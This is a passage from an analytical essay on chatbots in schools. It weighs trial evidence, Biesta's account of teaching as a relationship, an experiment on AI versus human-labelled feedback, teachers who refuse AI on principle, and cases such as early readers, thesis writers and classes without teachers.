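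Two further findings favour the critics. Students who knew least at the start did not seem to gain extra benefit from ChatGPT, perhaps because they didn't know what to ask. Some beginners got ChatGPT and a list of the essential topics and the order to study them in. They averaged 45% on the test, against 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and the list seemed to help students with weak AI skills most, though both differences were only marginally significant. Still, the list was subject knowledge that somebody else supplied, and another hour of study a day made no difference. Anand and Idan recommend that companies train staff in AI skills for 60 to 90 minutes, but they did not test such training.

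The critics' second point, that relying on chatbots early keeps students from gaining knowledge, seems to hold mainly for students who copy answers, as in the Turkish and Chinese studies. A student who has had a chatbot do her algebra for a year is poorly prepared to notice a missing bracket in its working.

OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) suggests developing skills first without generative AI, then with educational AI tools, and only then with general-purpose ones. This order fits the evidence on checking chatbots' output. It also means that the history teacher, rather than a separate AI teacher, is the right person to show students what a chatbot's account of 1914 leaves out. Until students can find such gaps themselves, someone else has to check for them. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of a university course, favours having a named tutor check AI-made study materials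 over leaving it to students, particularly in large introductory courses, where preparation varies most.

### What students get from a person

Some teachers refuse to use chatbots because they think students need more from school than knowledge. They argue that students get the rest from people they trust who pay attention to them, and that a chatbot takes up time and questions that would otherwise go to those people.

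The Dutch philosopher Gert Biesta developed a version of this view. He distinguishes three purposes of education: giving students knowledge and skills, introducing them to traditions and ways of living, and helping them become people who decide for themselves how to act. Tests mostly measure the first. In *The three gifts of teaching* (2020), he describes what teaching gives a student beyond learning.

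The first gift Biesta describes is something the student didn't ask for. A fifteen-year-old who has never heard of Emily Dickinson won't ask a chatbot about her, but an English teacher can read one of her poems to a reluctant class, and a couple of students may go home and read another. The second gift is a truth together with the means to recognise it as true. The third, which he calls being given yourself, is harder to define. Roughly, a teacher treats a student as someone whose response matters, for example by asking what she would have done in a soldier's place and waiting for her answer.

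SingTeach's *Education in relation to the world* (2026) presents Biesta's idea of teaching as an act of pointing, in which the teacher directs students' attention to something in the world and leaves them room to respond in their own way. *Joint attention, the pedagogical relation and pedagogical tact* (Lewin and Waterman-Evans, 2024) similarly treats education as a relation between educator, student and world, in which attention is decisive. A teacher who obviously cares whether a date is right also sets an example, whereas a chatbot can correct the date but gives students no reason to want to be like it.

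Biesta's account doesn't rule out chatbots. A teacher who hands students a microscope is still pointing at something, and so is one who has them question a chatbot about the causes of a war and then argue about its answer. A developer can also program a chatbot to bring up topics a student hasn't asked about, although someone still has to decide which topics are worth raising. The argument is strongest against a chatbot that takes over the conversation between teacher and student. It hardly applies to a teacher who uses one to draft a quiz, though the students in Turkey whose teachers had a chatbot lost some motivation.

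Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* makes a practical case for the same view. Many people have started a free online Python course and given it up, although the explanations were good. A class gives people classmates to keep up with and a teacher who notices when they are missing. The students in Tennessee who ignored Khanmigo had a similar problem.

### The same feedback under two labels

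If a relationship with a person matters, students might work harder when they think a person has read their work. Morris and Maes (2026) tested this in *Same Feedback, Different Source* with 148 adults who took an online tutorial in making pictures with code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback from the same instructions. One group got it after five seconds, labelled as AI. Another got it after a minute with the same label, and a third got it after a minute and was meant to believe it came from a human teaching assistant.

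People who believed their feedback came from the assistant spent about 16 minutes on each part of the tutorial, compared with 12 for those who waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations. But Morris and Maes tested five kinds of behaviour, so they had set a stricter significance threshold in advance (p < 0.01) to reduce the risk of a chance finding. This result missed it, at p = 0.013.

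The larger problem is that 23 of the 50 people in the third group didn't believe the label. They spent 0.70 SD less time working than the people who had waited for AI feedback, wrote simpler code and skimmed the comments more. The average for everyone who got the human label is (27 × 0.61 − 23 × 0.70) / 50, or about 0.01 SD. This average is the fairer comparison because people were randomly assigned the label but not their belief in it, and it shows no effect on working time. The researchers also asked about belief only at the end, when people who had enjoyed the tutorial may have been more likely to think a person was involved.

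The experiment is a weak test of Biesta's view because nobody had met the assistant, and a label on a stranger's comments can't create much trust. Morris and Maes expect students to believe a teacher they know, which they think would make the benefit more reliable. Their results are more useful as a warning to teachers who send a chatbot's comments under their own names, since students who suspect this may put in less effort than if the teacher had told them.

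### Attention and embarrassment

Supporters of chatbots reply that a chatbot may improve relationships between teachers and students by taking over routine work. In a one-hour lesson with 30 students, a teacher has two minutes for each. If a chatbot answers the simple questions of 20 of them, she can spend six minutes with each of the other ten. This helps those ten, but she may miss common mistakes, as she may when a chatbot comments on essays, and she may get to know the other 20 less well.

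Some students also find it easier to ask a chatbot questions than to ask a person. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reports interviews with computer science students about tutors they believed were human or AI. Four found the human more motivating, and one of them valued "the human connection thing". Five felt more pressure or anxiety with the human. One said of the AI, "I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge." Another didn't want to overwhelm a person with questions but was happy to send the AI several at once.

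A chatbot is clearly better than nothing for a student who would otherwise ask nobody. Students who would have asked their teacher may be worse off, and in Maryland, students who used the chatbot were more likely to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions. People also have to learn to ask for help in front of others. A teacher can get some of both benefits by having shy students try a question on the chatbot before bringing it to her.

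### Refusing on principle

In July 2025 a group of educators published *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI*, which has 1,467 signatures. The signatories pledge not to use generative AI to mark work, give feedback or design any part of a course. They also refuse to rewrite the curriculum to include it for the sake of AI literacy, and they want schools to honour students' right to refuse it.

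Some critics of generative AI in education argue that there is too little evidence that students learn from it, a point that was stronger before trials such as the one in Sierra Leone. They also argue that education should help people exercise their own agency and that generative AI undermines it. This seems right about a student who has a chatbot write her essay, but less convincing about one who asks it to explain a theorem. Finally, they object to exploitative labour, the use of creators' work without permission, and greenhouse gas emissions. Showing that students learn more wouldn't answer these objections, because a teacher may decline to benefit from a wrong however useful the result is.

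Teachers teach partly by example, and students who see an adult give up a convenience for a reason learn something from it, whether or not they agree. This is a reason to refuse chatbots even though one teacher's refusal won't change how companies build their models, and the same teacher probably owns a phone with a troubling supply chain. Students also seem to lose fairly little when a teacher refuses. Teachers' own comments led to revisions about as good as those from AI comments, and the planning tools tested in England saved teachers less than an hour a week.

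Refusing to use chatbots is harder to defend when one teacher makes the choice for everyone. A head of department who bans chatbots also decides for colleagues who need the time they could save, and students may miss the few lessons on AI that would be useful to them. *The Right to Resist* (Furze, 2025) defends the letter as claiming a right to refuse, not calling for a ban. On that reading, teachers who adopt chatbots should also accommodate objectors, for example by offering an equivalent exercise to a student who doesn't want to use one.

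### Three hard cases

*Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools* asks for a halt to generative AI products that affect children from preschool to the end of secondary school. The case for a pause is much stronger for young children than for those about to finish school. A seven-year-old who is learning to read gains almost nothing from AI literacy, because she can't yet read a written answer, let alone check it, and the chatbots she uses as an adult will hardly resemble today's. She also depends heavily on an adult who listens to her, notices that she guesses words from their first letter, and is pleased when she gets to the end of the page.

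A child's reading teacher could still use a chatbot before the lesson. Beginners need stories made only of letters they have learned, and these are tedious to write. Given s, a, t, p, i and n, a chatbot might produce "Pat sat. Nan taps a tin." The teacher can check such a story in seconds, and the child reads it aloud to her, so their relationship is unaffected. Software that listens to a child read is harder to judge. It might help a child who has nobody to read to at home, but children in the reading trials mostly ignored their platform when they had to use it alone.

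The balance is different for a final-year student writing a thesis, who knows her subject reasonably well and will soon have a job in which colleagues use AI. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills researchers need, found that studies most often named expertise in the field and oversight of AI output. But she acquires much of that expertise by writing the thesis. If a chatbot suggests twelve articles, she can confirm in ten minutes that they exist, but she has to read them to find out whether any contradict her argument and whether the most important article is missing from the list.

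A thesis supervisor could allow a student to use a chatbot to find articles and criticise drafts, but require her to choose the question and write the argument herself. A conversation about the thesis, without a chatbot, would show whether she understands it and give her an hour with someone who has thought about her question. She may remember that conversation longer than her mark. If she would rather not use AI at all, little in a thesis requires it.

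The third case is a class with no qualified teacher. The argument from human relationships usually assumes the alternative to a chatbot is a good teacher, but here it may be an untrained adult with a few textbooks, or nobody. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* describes a child in Ghana who practises algebra with an AI tutor on WhatsApp as well as with his teacher. It also points out that a third of humanity is offline, probably including many of the classes that most need help.

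The trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone don't cover this case, because teachers were present in both and did much of the work. They do suggest that a class without a teacher would lack someone to choose the topics, keep students working and catch mistakes. An untrained adult can do some of this. She can know the children, expect them to turn up and care whether they try. A chatbot can supply explanations she can't give, and a qualified teacher elsewhere could choose the lessons and check them for many classes at once.

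A government might treat the chatbot as a reason not to train or hire a teacher. That danger is a reason to press for a teacher, but it isn't a good reason to deny this year's class the chatbot's explanations.
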